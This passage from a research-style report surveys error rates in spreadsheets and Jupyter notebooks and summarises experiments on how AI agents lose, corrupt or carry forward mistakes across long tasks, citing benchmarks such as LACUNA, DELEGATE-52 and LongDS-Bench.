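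The study's figures aren't directly comparable with the 94% from commercial audits. The developers were volunteers who chose a spreadsheet they understood well and had built within the past year. The researchers also ignored most numbers typed into formulas, which had been the most common problem in the audit of 50 spreadsheets.

### What people get wrong when they build a spreadsheet

In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same written problem and compare each spreadsheet with the known solution, so they can count every error. The average cell error rate of 3.9% used in the compounding examples comes from 14 such studies with 967 participants, all working alone.

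Many spreadsheets contain errors even when the task is easy. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko had 72 business students prepare a bid for building a wall, a problem designed to require no specialist knowledge. Only 1.7% of their cells contained an error, or about 0.4 per spreadsheet, but 38% of the spreadsheets had at least one. The compounding formula gives a similar figure, about a third, for a spreadsheet of that size.

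Later experiments with the same task compared undergraduates, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience. The share of spreadsheets with errors was 35% in the first two groups and 24% in the third. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 members, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience. In another experiment described in *Spreadsheet Errors*, participants' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% had made one.

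Panko divides quantitative errors into three types:

- *Logic errors* come from using the wrong method or expressing the right one incorrectly in a formula.
- *Mechanical errors* are slips such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell.
- *Omission errors* leave out something that the calculation needs.

In one experiment, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In a version of the wall task, 44% were logic errors, 3% were mechanical and 53% were omissions. The wording of that task explains most of the omissions. It called for crews of two people working three eight-hour days, which makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour, and many participants forgot one of the three numbers. Leaving out the crew size gives 24 hours, which is a believable figure.

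Omissions made up less than 3% of the errors in the audit of 50 spreadsheets, but field audits probably undercount them. An auditor who has never met the developer may not know that anything is missing, whereas a laboratory researcher knows what the spreadsheet should contain. The categories also differ somewhat between the studies, and finished spreadsheets may really contain fewer omissions.

Laboratory error rates have their own weaknesses as estimates for working spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues point out that participants build small spreadsheets in a short time and hardly use them afterwards, whereas a company's workbook is usually larger and may improve as people find errors in it. In the development experiments they reviewed, error rates ranged from 2% to 17% of cells, depending on the task.

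### Failures that became public

Audits rarely trace whether a spreadsheet error affected a decision, but news reports and official inquiries sometimes do. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026, most of them from an archive of "horror stories" kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group.

Ordinary mistakes caused 71 of the 121 incidents, with 35 due to formula and logic errors, 19 to data entry, and 17 to mistakes in moving or rearranging data. In 1995, the investment company Fidelity had to withdraw a dividend estimate because someone had entered a $1.3 billion loss in a spreadsheet without its minus sign. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss of about $92 million caused by a wrong date. Data entry accounted for 16% of the incidents but only about 1% of the errors in the audit of 50 spreadsheets,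 which again suggests that auditors miss wrong inputs.

A well-known formula error affected a debate about economic policy. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its gross domestic product. Governments widely cited the finding to justify austerity. The formula for one of the averages behind it covered too few rows and left out five countries. The resulting average looked like any other, so the result did not reveal the error. Three other economists, Herndon, Ash and Pollin, found the omission after obtaining the spreadsheet, and their critique appeared in a journal in 2014. They also disputed other parts of the method, so the omission explains only part of the disagreement.

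The 2012 "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan involved a risk model that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been. If a price moves from 90 to 110, for example, the change of 20 is 20% of the average but only 10% of the sum. The model therefore understated the risk, and anyone who relied on its output started from a figure that was too low, however careful their own work was. The bank's inquiry found that staff had approved the model under pressure, that it relied on manual copying and pasting, and that it had too few resources.

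In both cases, the wrong number was plausible and nothing downstream conflicted with it. By contrast, Sutter County in California noticed in 2026 that it had received $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million, because of a shifted row in an Excel file. It returned the extra $80 million. A ventilation error in the design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went undiscovered for eight years, until the building was finished and judged unsafe to open. The repairs cost £16 million.

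Thorne and Collins recommend checking a spreadsheet's output against an independent source before acting on it. They also advise deciding how much to check by the importance of the decision rather than the size of the workbook. Individual errors differ greatly in impact, which supports the second recommendation.

Other incidents involved no wrong calculation. Leaks of hidden or embedded data, such as hidden rows or the source data behind a summary table, showed the clearest rise, from four of the 79 incidents before 2020 to eight of the 42 since. In the most serious case, a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants in hidden rows. The sender had looked at the sheet, and the visible part seemed fit to share. The numbers are small, and better reporting may explain part of the rise, since regulators now investigate and publicise such leaks.

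The collection shows what kinds of spreadsheet failure become public, but not how often spreadsheets fail. It leaves out errors that people corrected quietly or never traced to a spreadsheet, and the total number of spreadsheets in use is unknown. The categories are also approximate. Thorne and Collins used ChatGPT for a first grouping and then checked each case by hand, often using little more than a press report.

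### Workbooks built with AI

Thorne and Collins draw their evidence on the accuracy of AI-built spreadsheets from experiments and benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, not from audits of workbooks in use. In those tests, models handled simple tasks well but often gave plausible, wrong answers to complex ones. Newer models may do better, and benchmarks can't show which errors survive months of use and correction in an organisation.

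Thorne and Collins expect AI to reduce typing slips but introduce systematic errors, because a wrong AI-generated formula may be wrong everywhere it is reused. A workbook might then contain fewer separate errors, but each might affect more cells than the ten or so per error found in the audit of 50 spreadsheets. Auditors of AI-built workbooks would have to count both the errors and the affected cells to detect this. They would also need the original data to check the fixed numbers that agents tend to enter in place of formulas.

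## Observing notebooks: re-running them at scale and asking their users

Notebooks take less effort to check than spreadsheets, whose formulas an auditor has to read. A saved notebook usually holds both the code and its outputs, so anyone can run the code again and compare the new outputs with the saved ones. Researchers have done this automatically for hundreds of thousands of notebooks. Others have watched scientists at work, which helps explain how the two come to differ and why people put up with it.

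### Six hazards

Each hazard below can make a notebook's results differ from those of a clean run. Each line of code is a separate cell, except in the last row, where both lines are in one cell.

| Hazard | Upper line | Lower line | What happens | Sign in the execution counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells run out of order | `print(stock)` | `stock = 50` | The user runs the lower cell first, so the upper one prints 50. A run from the top stops, because `stock` doesn't exist yet. | 2 above 1 |
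| A cell run twice | `stock = 50` | `stock = stock - 5` | The user runs the lower cell twice, which leaves 40 instead of 45. | A gap (1, 3) |
| A deleted cell whose variable remains | `stock = 50` | `print(stock)` | The user runs the upper cell and deletes it. The lower cell prints 50 until the kernel restarts. | A gap (the 1 is missing) |
| An edited cell that nobody re-ran | `stock = 50` | `print(stock)` | The user runs the upper cell, changes 50 to 60 and runs only the lower cell, which prints 50. | None |
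| State left from an earlier session | `open("log", "a").write("x")` | `print(open("log").read())` | The file outlasts the kernel. The notebook prints "x" in the first session and "xx" in the second. | None |
| A cell that crashes halfway | `stock = stock - 5` | `print(stok)` | The subtraction runs before the misspelt name stops the cell. If the user fixes the spelling and runs the cell again, the stock has fallen by 10. | A gap after the second run |

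A half-executed cell is easy to overlook because the user sees an error message and fixes the line that caused it. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine learning in which a cell updates a model's parameters and then crashes while testing the model. Fixing the test and re-running the cell updates the parameters a second time. Jupyter has no built-in way to return to the state before the crash, so the usual safe repair is to restart the kernel and rerun the whole notebook. The paper cites an estimate by Freund and colleagues that about 74% of real notebooks contain cells that could leave the kernel in a partly updated state. Direct measurements of how often this actually happens are scarce.

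### What the saved files reveal

Pimentel, Murta and colleagues looked for traces of these hazards on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019). They collected 1,450,071 notebooks from repositories created between January 2013 and April 2018. After removing invalid files, empty notebooks and copies, they had 1,159,166.

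About 912,000 of the notebooks had a single possible execution order, with no repeated counts. Of these, 36% had cells that had run out of order, and 77% had at least one gap in the counts. The average gap represented about 13 missing runs.

A gap shows only that hidden state is possible, since many of the missing runs may have only displayed a table. Running a whole notebook again without restarting the kernel also leaves a gap before the first cell, and excluding these gaps lowers the share from 77% to 66%. The counts also miss cells that were edited but not run again.

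In a follow-up, the same team read 69 randomly chosen notebooks by hand. Six contained cells that somebody had clearly edited after running them. In some of these, for example, the code could not have produced the output beneath it. Six is probably an undercount, since many edits leave an output that still looks plausible. Eleven notebooks had repeated execution counts, in some cases because they mixed outputs from two sessions.

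### Why most notebooks fail to re-run

The team tried to run 863,878 Python notebooks with an unambiguous execution order. For each, they installed the packages its repository declared, or a standard scientific set if it declared none. They ran the cells in the order of their execution counts, allowing five minutes per notebook, and compared the new outputs with the saved ones character by character. Only 24.1% of the notebooks ran to the end, and 4.0% produced the same outputs.

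These two figures combine very different problems, which the paper's counts make it possible to separate:

| Outcome | Share of notebooks |
|---|---|
| Declared packages would not install | 8.7% |
| Stopped at a missing package | 29.2% |
| Stopped at an undefined name | 14.5% |
| Stopped at a missing or unreadable file | 12.6% |
| Stopped at another error | 9.7% |
| Reached the time limit | 1.2% |
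| Ran to the end with different outputs | 20.1% |
| Ran to the end with the same outputs | 4.0% |

Problems with packages and files stopped about half of the notebooks. Some authors had not uploaded their data, and others had used file locations that existed only on their own computers. These problems make a notebook hard to reuse, but they aren't evidence that the original analysis went wrong.

Package problems are at least partly fixable. Wang, Li and Zeller (2021), in *Restoring Execution Environments of Jupyter Notebooks*, found that more than 90% of published notebooks don't state which packages they need. Their tool, SnifferDog, infers the packages and versions from the code. According to results quoted in a post of the same title on the software research website It Will Never Work in Theory (2023), the tool produced installation requirements for 315 of 340 notebooks, and 284 of those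 315 then ran automatically. This was a lab test, so the success rate may be lower for GitHub notebooks in general. Versions matter too. When Pimentel's team installed nearly all the popular packages in their follow-up, fewer notebooks stopped at a missing package, but more stopped because a newer version had changed or removed a function.

Undefined names are the errors most closely tied to execution order, but replaying cells in order of their execution counts caused many of them. An execution count records only a cell's latest run. If a user runs a cell that defines a price, then a cell that uses it, and then the first cell again, the counts are 3 and 2. A replay in count order then runs the second cell first and crashes because the price is undefined, although the notebook works from top to bottom. The follow-up replayed notebooks in both orders, and its figures imply that undefined names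 stopped about 15% of runs in count order but only about 4% from top to bottom.

That improvement raised the share of notebooks that ran to the end only slightly, from 23.2% to 25.8%. Each run stops at its first error, so fixing one problem often exposes the next. Most notebooks load their packages near the top, so a missing package hides any errors further down. The table above therefore counts only first failures and probably understates later ones.

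The 20.1% that ran but produced different outputs also did so for a mix of reasons. Hidden state can change a result, but so can random numbers, the current date or a new version of a plotting package. The compared text included the execution counts, so a gap in the counts could make a notebook fail the comparison even if all its results were the same.

### How much the order of cells matters

In their follow-up, Pimentel's team increased the share of reproducible notebooks from 4.90% to 15.04% by changing the order of cells, the installed packages and the rules for comparing outputs. The order of cells explains very little of the increase, although *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain, Koop and colleagues, 2025) attributes the increase to trying different cell orders.

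The 4.90% is essentially the original 4.03% with a smaller denominator. It leaves out repositories that had since disappeared from GitHub and notebooks whose declared packages would not install. The other runs used isolated environments so one notebook could not affect the next. "Lenient" in the table means the comparison ignored differences in details such as counts, dates, warnings and images.

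| Packages installed | Order of cells | Ran to the end | Same outputs, exact | Same outputs, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared packages or standard set | Counts | 26.1% | 4.9% | Not measured |
| Standard set, isolated | Counts | 23.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% |
| Standard set, isolated | Top to bottom | 25.8% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| As many as possible, isolated | Counts | 22.6% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| As many as possible, isolated | Top to bottom | 25.4% | 8.8% | 15.0% |

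With everything else equal, switching to top-to-bottom order added between 0.1 and 2.1 percentage points. Installing more packages added about three points to the exact matches, although the sets of notebooks differed somewhat. The lenient comparison added the most, about six points in the last row. Nearly half of that came from ignoring images, which would count two completely different plots as a match. When images were compared too, the best rate was 12.3%.

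The team tried running the cells in only two orders, though, and other orders may work where both fail. In *Assessing and Restoring Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2020) studied 936 published notebooks that could run in principle, which rules out most package problems. Hossain and colleagues report that more than 70% of these notebooks did not reproduce their results, and that the causes included randomness, changed visualisations and cells run in the wrong order.

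The team also built Osiris, a tool that searches for an order for running the cells that reproduces the saved outputs. The short paper *Restoring Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2020) reports that Osiris found one for 82% of the executable notebooks. That is more than three times as many as earlier methods, which must therefore have succeeded for about 27% at most. So cell order seems to be a minor cause of failure across all GitHub notebooks, but a major one among those that can run at all.

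An order that reproduces the outputs isn't necessarily the one the author used, and it may leave different values in memory, as the three-cell price example showed.

### What a matching output proves

A notebook that re-runs successfully can still be wrong. If the London Whale risk model had been a notebook, it would have produced the same wrong outputs on every run. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work on visualisation that makes the same point. Few notebooks contain direct tests of correctness. Pimentel and colleagues found that only 1.5% of valid Python notebooks loaded a testing package.

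A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. One of the plots that Hossain and colleagues re-ran had different colours, a different size and no grid lines, but it showed the same results. It scored 0.67 out of 1 on their similarity measure but would have failed an exact comparison. If a number has changed, either version may be the right one. For example, if a saved total is 1,210 and a clean run gives 1,100, the author may have run the price increase twice by accident, or may have wanted two increases and never written the second one into the code.

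The comparison also covers only what the notebook displays. In the follow-up's sample of notebooks read by hand, 28% also wrote files, and a file can be wrong even when the displayed output matches exactly.

Longer notebooks did much worse. In one set of top-to-bottom runs, 15.1% of notebooks with nine cells or fewer gave the same outputs, compared with 2.6% of those with 37 or more. The compounding formula predicts a decline like this. But long notebooks may also use more packages and data, so the difference doesn't measure errors per cell.

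These notebooks are also a poor sample of careful work. About 22% contained words such as "homework" or "assignment". Pimentel and colleagues also summarise interviews by Kery and colleagues with 21 data scientists. Some used notebooks as scratchpads or later moved the code elsewhere. When they intended to share a notebook, they cleaned it up by merging small cells, adding notes and putting the steps in order. In the follow-up, notebooks from popular repositories reproduced their outputs in up to 21% of cases, compared with 15% overall.

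A colleague would also do more than an automatic script to get a notebook running, such as reading the documentation and downloading missing data. But the documentation may be sparse. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) found that 29% of scientific notebooks contained no explanatory text cells.

Researchers still rely on the 2019 figures. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* quotes the 24% and the 4%, and Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*, repeat the 36% for notebooks with cells run out of order. The figures describe notebooks from 2018 or earlier, before AI agents wrote and ran them. Agents may well leave a different mix of problems, such as fewer undeclared packages but more cells re-run after a crash.

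### Why scientists run cells out of order

People often have good reasons for not working from top to bottom, so the 36% isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. For *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025) watched 20 scientists do their own work for up to an hour each and then interviewed them. All were from one institution and 15 were graduate students, so the study is better evidence of how people come to work out of order than of how often they do.

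Saving time was one reason. One participant's data took two or three minutes to load, so it made sense to load them once and re-run only the later steps. Another kept several tasks in one notebook, ran the first cell to load the packages and then skipped to the relevant section. Comparing results was another reason. One participant put different versions of an algorithm in separate cells, because re-running a single cell would have overwritten the earlier output.

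The same freedom caused trouble during the sessions. One participant edited a cell to use a shortened input file, to speed up some tests, but forgot to run the cell. The tests kept using the full data, which wasted time and created another bug to solve.

Another participant had trouble with a half-executed cell. A loop was supposed to update one row of a table at a time, but a missing index made it overwrite a whole column on the first pass, and it crashed on the second. When the participant re-ran the cell to see the error again, it crashed on the first pass because the column was already wrong. After 15 minutes, they asked the interviewer for help. They had to both correct the code and reload the data.

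### How they protect themselves

Several participants restarted the kernel and ran all the cells, either to check that the notebook worked in order or because they had lost track of its state. One said of a colleague's notebook, "I don't know if I've reset the state." Five routinely kept their cells in linear order. Others merged cells that depended on each other, or put an experiment into a function and called it in the same cell, so that they could change a setting and run the code in one step. One participant debugged a broken notebook by copying it into a blank one, section by section, until something failed.

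When loading or computing takes a long time, restarting is least attractive and people have the most reason to run cells selectively. One participant split up slow cells to avoid repeating long computations, then lost track of which cells had run since the last change. They had to repeat all the long computations anyway.

At the end of each session, the researchers asked the participants to re-run their notebooks in order. Two of the 20 could not reproduce their earlier work, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. These re-runs test for hidden state better than the GitHub runs, because the participants still had their own computers, packages and data. One of the two failures may have had a different cause, because that participant had earlier missed a message that a package had failed to install. The other participant was among the five who tried to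 keep their cells in linear order, so the habit alone does not guarantee a consistent notebook.

Participants mostly judged correctness by looking at the outputs. One converted a column of categories to numbers, checked the result, and then converted three more columns without checking because the first had worked. Another copied code within a notebook and forgot to change a variable name. The old variable still existed, so the code ran without an error. The participant noticed the mistake when a plot looked wrong, but later made the same kind of mistake and missed it. Restarting the notebook and running every cell would probably not have helped, because the notebook's own code would have defined the old variable again.

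## Controlled experiments: agents whose state is kept, lost or handed on

When a saved notebook no longer reproduces its outputs, researchers can seldom tell from the notebook whether the cause is hidden state, a missing file or a newer plotting package. They can separate such causes in experiments with agents by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only what survives from one step to the next. They have cleared variables from memory, removed earlier results from the context, planted mistakes in the agent's history and sent one document through a long series of sessions.

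### Clearing the variables between steps

In *Agents Learn Their Runtime*, May, Salgarkar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent learns to work with one kind of kernel and then has to use another. They trained two copies of the small open model Qwen3-8B, each on 1,000 recorded runs of the same kind of puzzle. In one copy's training runs, variables lasted from step to step, while in the other's the harness cleared them after every step. Each copy then solved new puzzles both with and without lasting variables.

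In the puzzle, the agent packs the most valuable set of items it can within a weight limit. It has to inspect an item to learn its weight and value, and it can't inspect them all. Some classes of item are forbidden, which the agent discovers only when it tries to take one. A single script can't solve the puzzle, so the agent has to carry information forward. Clearing the variables makes this harder but not impossible, because the earlier outputs stay in the context as text.

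The table shows the results for 100 hard puzzles. *Tokens* are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines what a run costs.

| Trained with | Run with | Share of the best possible value | Runs with missing-variable errors | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting variables | Lasting variables | 75.4% | 0% | 18,612 |
| Lasting variables | Cleared variables | 68.2% | 80% | 67,925 |
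| Cleared variables | Lasting variables | 72.5% | 0% | 54,665 |
| Cleared variables | Cleared variables | 67.7% | 0% | 67,898 |

The copy that had learned to rely on lasting variables kept referring to variables that no longer existed. Its instructions included examples of how to work without lasting variables, and every result listed the variables that still existed, but neither prevented the errors. In many runs it tried to rebuild the missing variables, hit another error and tried again until it had used up much of its budget.

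The opposite mismatch mainly wasted tokens. The copy trained with cleared variables imported its software packages again at every step and never reused an earlier variable, even when the kernel kept them all. It used almost three times as many tokens as the copy trained with a kernel that kept them.

None of the differences in solution quality between the trained copies was statistically significant. With only 100 puzzles, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points, and its two measures of quality gave opposite results. The copy trained with lasting variables collected 75% of the possible value when it had them and 68% when it didn't, but it found the best possible selection 7 times with them and 14 times without.

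A missing variable is also fairly harmless damage, because the code stops with an error. If the harness had restored an outdated value instead, the code would have run and the agent would have had no reason to investigate. The study shows that agents can depend heavily on kept state, but it provides little evidence of what they do when that state is wrong.

Some of the trouble had causes other than the mismatch. May and colleagues classed 49 of the mismatched runs as unstable, meaning that errors made up more than half of the steps or piled up near the end. By the same criteria, 34 runs were unstable even when the copy trained with lasting variables kept them, compared with one or none for the other copy. The training recordings with cleared variables also contained about three times as much text as those with lasting variables.

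A small model trained on a single puzzle may be unusually rigid, but there is some independent evidence for the general pattern. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* describes tests in 16 environments with reworded interfaces and unchanged tasks. In several environments, agents trained on recorded runs did much worse after the rewording, while other agents were often more stable.

Larger models without such special training seem to cope with either kind of kernel. Mao and colleagues had ten models write code to complete simulated errands such as scheduling and shopping. GPT-5.4 completed 71.5% of the tasks when every piece of code started from an empty environment and 80.0% when variables lasted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 83.9% to 80.6%. For all three, the amount of distinct text per run fell by more than half when variables lasted. That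 version also let agents look up tool descriptions on demand and use corrections from earlier errors, so the differences can't be attributed to persistence alone. Together with the puzzle results, this suggests that lasting variables reduce the amount of text more reliably than they improve answers.

### Removing an earlier result

An agent can also lose information from its context. Mehrotra and colleagues built a test framework called LACUNA to study this. Its harness clears the context at every step and restores only a limited number of recent results. Because LACUNA generates the tasks, the researchers know exactly which earlier results each step needs. They also run every task with all the required results in the context, which lets them tell whether an agent failed because it had lost an input or because the calculation was too hard.

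In one LACUNA task, the agent alternates between storing a value and recalling an earlier one. It may have to recall any of eight values, but it can see only four. Mehrotra and colleagues took the recall steps whose value was missing and compared three conditions:

| What the harness added | Correct answers on these steps |
|---|---|
| The missing value | 100% |
| Nothing | 11.3% |
| An irrelevant value of the same length | 0% |

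The four models could evidently do the task, and adding text of the same length did not help them, so the missing value must have caused the errors. They did worse with an irrelevant value than with no value. They presumably mistook the irrelevant value for the one they needed, whereas a model with no value had to guess and was sometimes right. If so, a wrong entry in a notebook or file may be more harmful than an empty one.

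Missing results also produced further errors. In another task, each step adds a new number to two earlier results. In all 27 trials with restricted memory, the first mistake came at the first step with a missing input. One run of 64 steps contained 19 errors at steps with missing inputs, 26 *cascade errors* (wrong results from correct work on wrong inputs) and no independent arithmetic mistakes. Someone who checked only the final answers would have found 45 wrong steps, but supplying the missing inputs would presumably have prevented them all.

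The type of calculation matters a good deal. When each step took the largest of several earlier results instead of their sum, the models got 64% of the affected steps right with nothing restored, because many of the lost results were smaller than one that remained.

More storage helps an agent only if it holds the results that later steps could need. In one comparison, the agent had room for all 16 such results but used a common rule that discards whatever has gone unused for longest, and its accuracy was 41%. Accuracy rose to 93% when the agent kept exactly those 16 results, and also when the discarded results were restored.

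Letting the model decide what to write down had mixed effects. Compared with the same common rule, it raised accuracy from 66% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 65% to 75% for GPT-5.6, but lowered it from 62% to 44% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Storing values under labels, as in a table, instead of in free text helped more consistently, improving accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points for all four models.

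An agent that is allowed to recompute a lost result can also stop too soon. In 88 attempts, the model chose which earlier results to read and the harness did the arithmetic. The model succeeded 69 times, always with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19 attempts, it stopped before it had everything it needed.

LACUNA removes information on purpose, so it can't show how often real agents lose something important. Mehrotra and colleagues looked for signs of this in 4,987 runs by software agents. In general, the longer ago an agent had last seen a file, the less often it went back to it. In failed runs, this decline was steeper for the files that mattered to the solution, by about 5% for every doubling of the distance since the file was last seen. This may be because failing agents lose track of what they have read, or because agents pursuing the wrong approach see no reason to return to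 the right file.

### Planting mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues kept all the information in the context but made some of it wrong. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the chance that Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this part of the study, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

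A wrong total makes all later totals wrong, so a simple count of wrong answers would have mixed new mistakes with inherited ones. Sinha and colleagues therefore counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy still declined over the run, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Larger models coped better with long contexts but were no less affected by their own mistakes.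 One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps or check their answers was not enough to prevent the effect, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped. The reasoning models' written reasoning never referred to their earlier answers, so reasoning and removing earlier turns may both work by keeping old answers out of the new calculation.

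Reasoning may stop an agent from repeating its bad habits, but by itself it often doesn't correct a wrong value in persistent state that the agent has good reason to use. If an earlier step has left an incorrect price of 121 in the kernel, later code that uses the price will read 121 however carefully the model reasons.

The running total is also much simpler than real work, where an agent may choose between many actions and undo some of its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning is also a significant cause of failure in three agent benchmarks that are more realistic, covering household tasks in a text game, general assistance and online shopping. They tested models from 2025.

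### Sending one document through many sessions

The running-total experiment keeps the mistakes in the conversation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) instead lets mistakes reach later steps only through the document. Every edit in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, takes place in a new session that receives the current files but none of the earlier conversation.

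The benchmark uses real documents from 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. Each edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, one task is to split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the reverse is to merge those files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a model answer for every task. A full test is ten such round trips, or 20 edits.

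A program then compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, it scores the ingredients, the steps and the tips separately. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams or reordering the ingredients makes no difference. Each field has its own formula, and the score isn't the share of lines that survive. A mistake that the reverse edit happens to undo doesn't lower the score.

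All 19 models damaged the documents. The table gives the three best and, for comparison, an older model. A severe loss is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
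| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, but few individual documents lost close to that amount. Many stayed nearly intact, while others lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. Laban and colleagues found that severe losses accounted for about 80% of all the damage. This uneven pattern may be why the average falls more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content on every round trip, it would have finished at about 56% instead of 71.5%.

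Because the losses are uneven, someone who delegates work can't infer much from a few good edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, but GPT-5 finished at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it, which a reader would probably find harder to notice than a missing section.

Larger documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents ten times as long. Removing related but unnecessary files from the context raised its usual score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Over 100 edits, its score fell below 60%. None of the four models' scores in that test levelled off, though they fell more slowly over time.

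Four OpenAI models did worse when they could read files, write files and run code. After 20 edits, they lost an average of 6 percentage points more than they did without these tools, ranging from about 3 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to 9 for GPT-4.1. With tools, the models had to read two to five times as much text. An agent that changes one line with a program can't accidentally rewrite the rest of the file, but the models often rewrote whole files instead of using code. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%.

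This result is limited evidence about tools in general, because Laban and colleagues tested only a basic set of tools and left out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Code should help most with those edits.

Python code was the clear exception to the losses. A model counted as ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models reached that level for Python. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on highly structured and repetitive files than on ordinary prose, probably because developers can more easily train them on material whose answers a program can check.

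Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after its researchers' paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test of whether content survives when people hardly check the work between steps. The scores do not measure whether a model completed the requested task or satisfied its user. Microsoft puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and below 1% on average for Python. Microsoft also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in the claim, and the post gives no measurements of how much these safeguards help.

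The tested models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o and had a final score almost five times as high.

### Long analyses in one notebook

People who analyse data usually stay in one session and keep changing their minds. They set a definition, try another for a single question and later return to an earlier version. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns real public notebooks into 68 conversations of this kind, with 2,225 requests, about 33 per conversation. The agent works in a notebook whose kernel keeps its variables throughout the conversation, and it can see the earlier requests, answers and executed code.

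One conversation, about possible markets for the streaming service Netflix, has 36 requests. The 18th is a what-if question with a different cutoff for film length, which applies only to that question. The 24th is for the current top markets using the scores from the 12th request, before the analyst introduced a penalty. On average, a request depended on results from about 11 requests earlier.

Such requests are risky in a kernel. If the agent answers the 18th request by overwriting the variable that holds the cutoff and doesn't restore the old value, every later calculation will use a cutoff that the user meant to try only once. The resulting table of scores would still look normal.

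Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, at 48.45%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 43.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.6%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a conversation and the last. The models were best at setting up an analysis, worse at updating it, and worse still at making temporary changes and returning to an earlier version. Xu and colleagues attribute between 52% and 69% of the failures, depending on the model, to *long-horizon errors*. Most of these were wrong results carried forward or mistakes about which version of the analysis applied.

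Unlike the running-total experiment, LongDS scores each answer only against the correct one, so correct work on a wrong input earns no credit. The drop of 47 points therefore combines new mistakes with inherited ones. Later requests may also be harder because they can depend on more earlier results. A fairer way to test for decline would be to give the agent a correct notebook halfway through and score its answers to the remaining requests.

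Taking more steps did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 170 steps per conversation and GPT-5.4 took 69, yet GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate. On a smaller sample of conversations, the more capable coding agent Codex beat the standard setup with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is keeping the analysis in the correct state, not the number of steps. But they did not run the same conversations with a kernel that doesn't keep state, so the benchmark can't show how many errors came from hidden state and how many from misunderstanding what the user meant.

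A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 93% of the answers they checked. It was also one of the five models tested and came last, so any bias in its own favour can't have been large.

### Does a complete history protect an agent?

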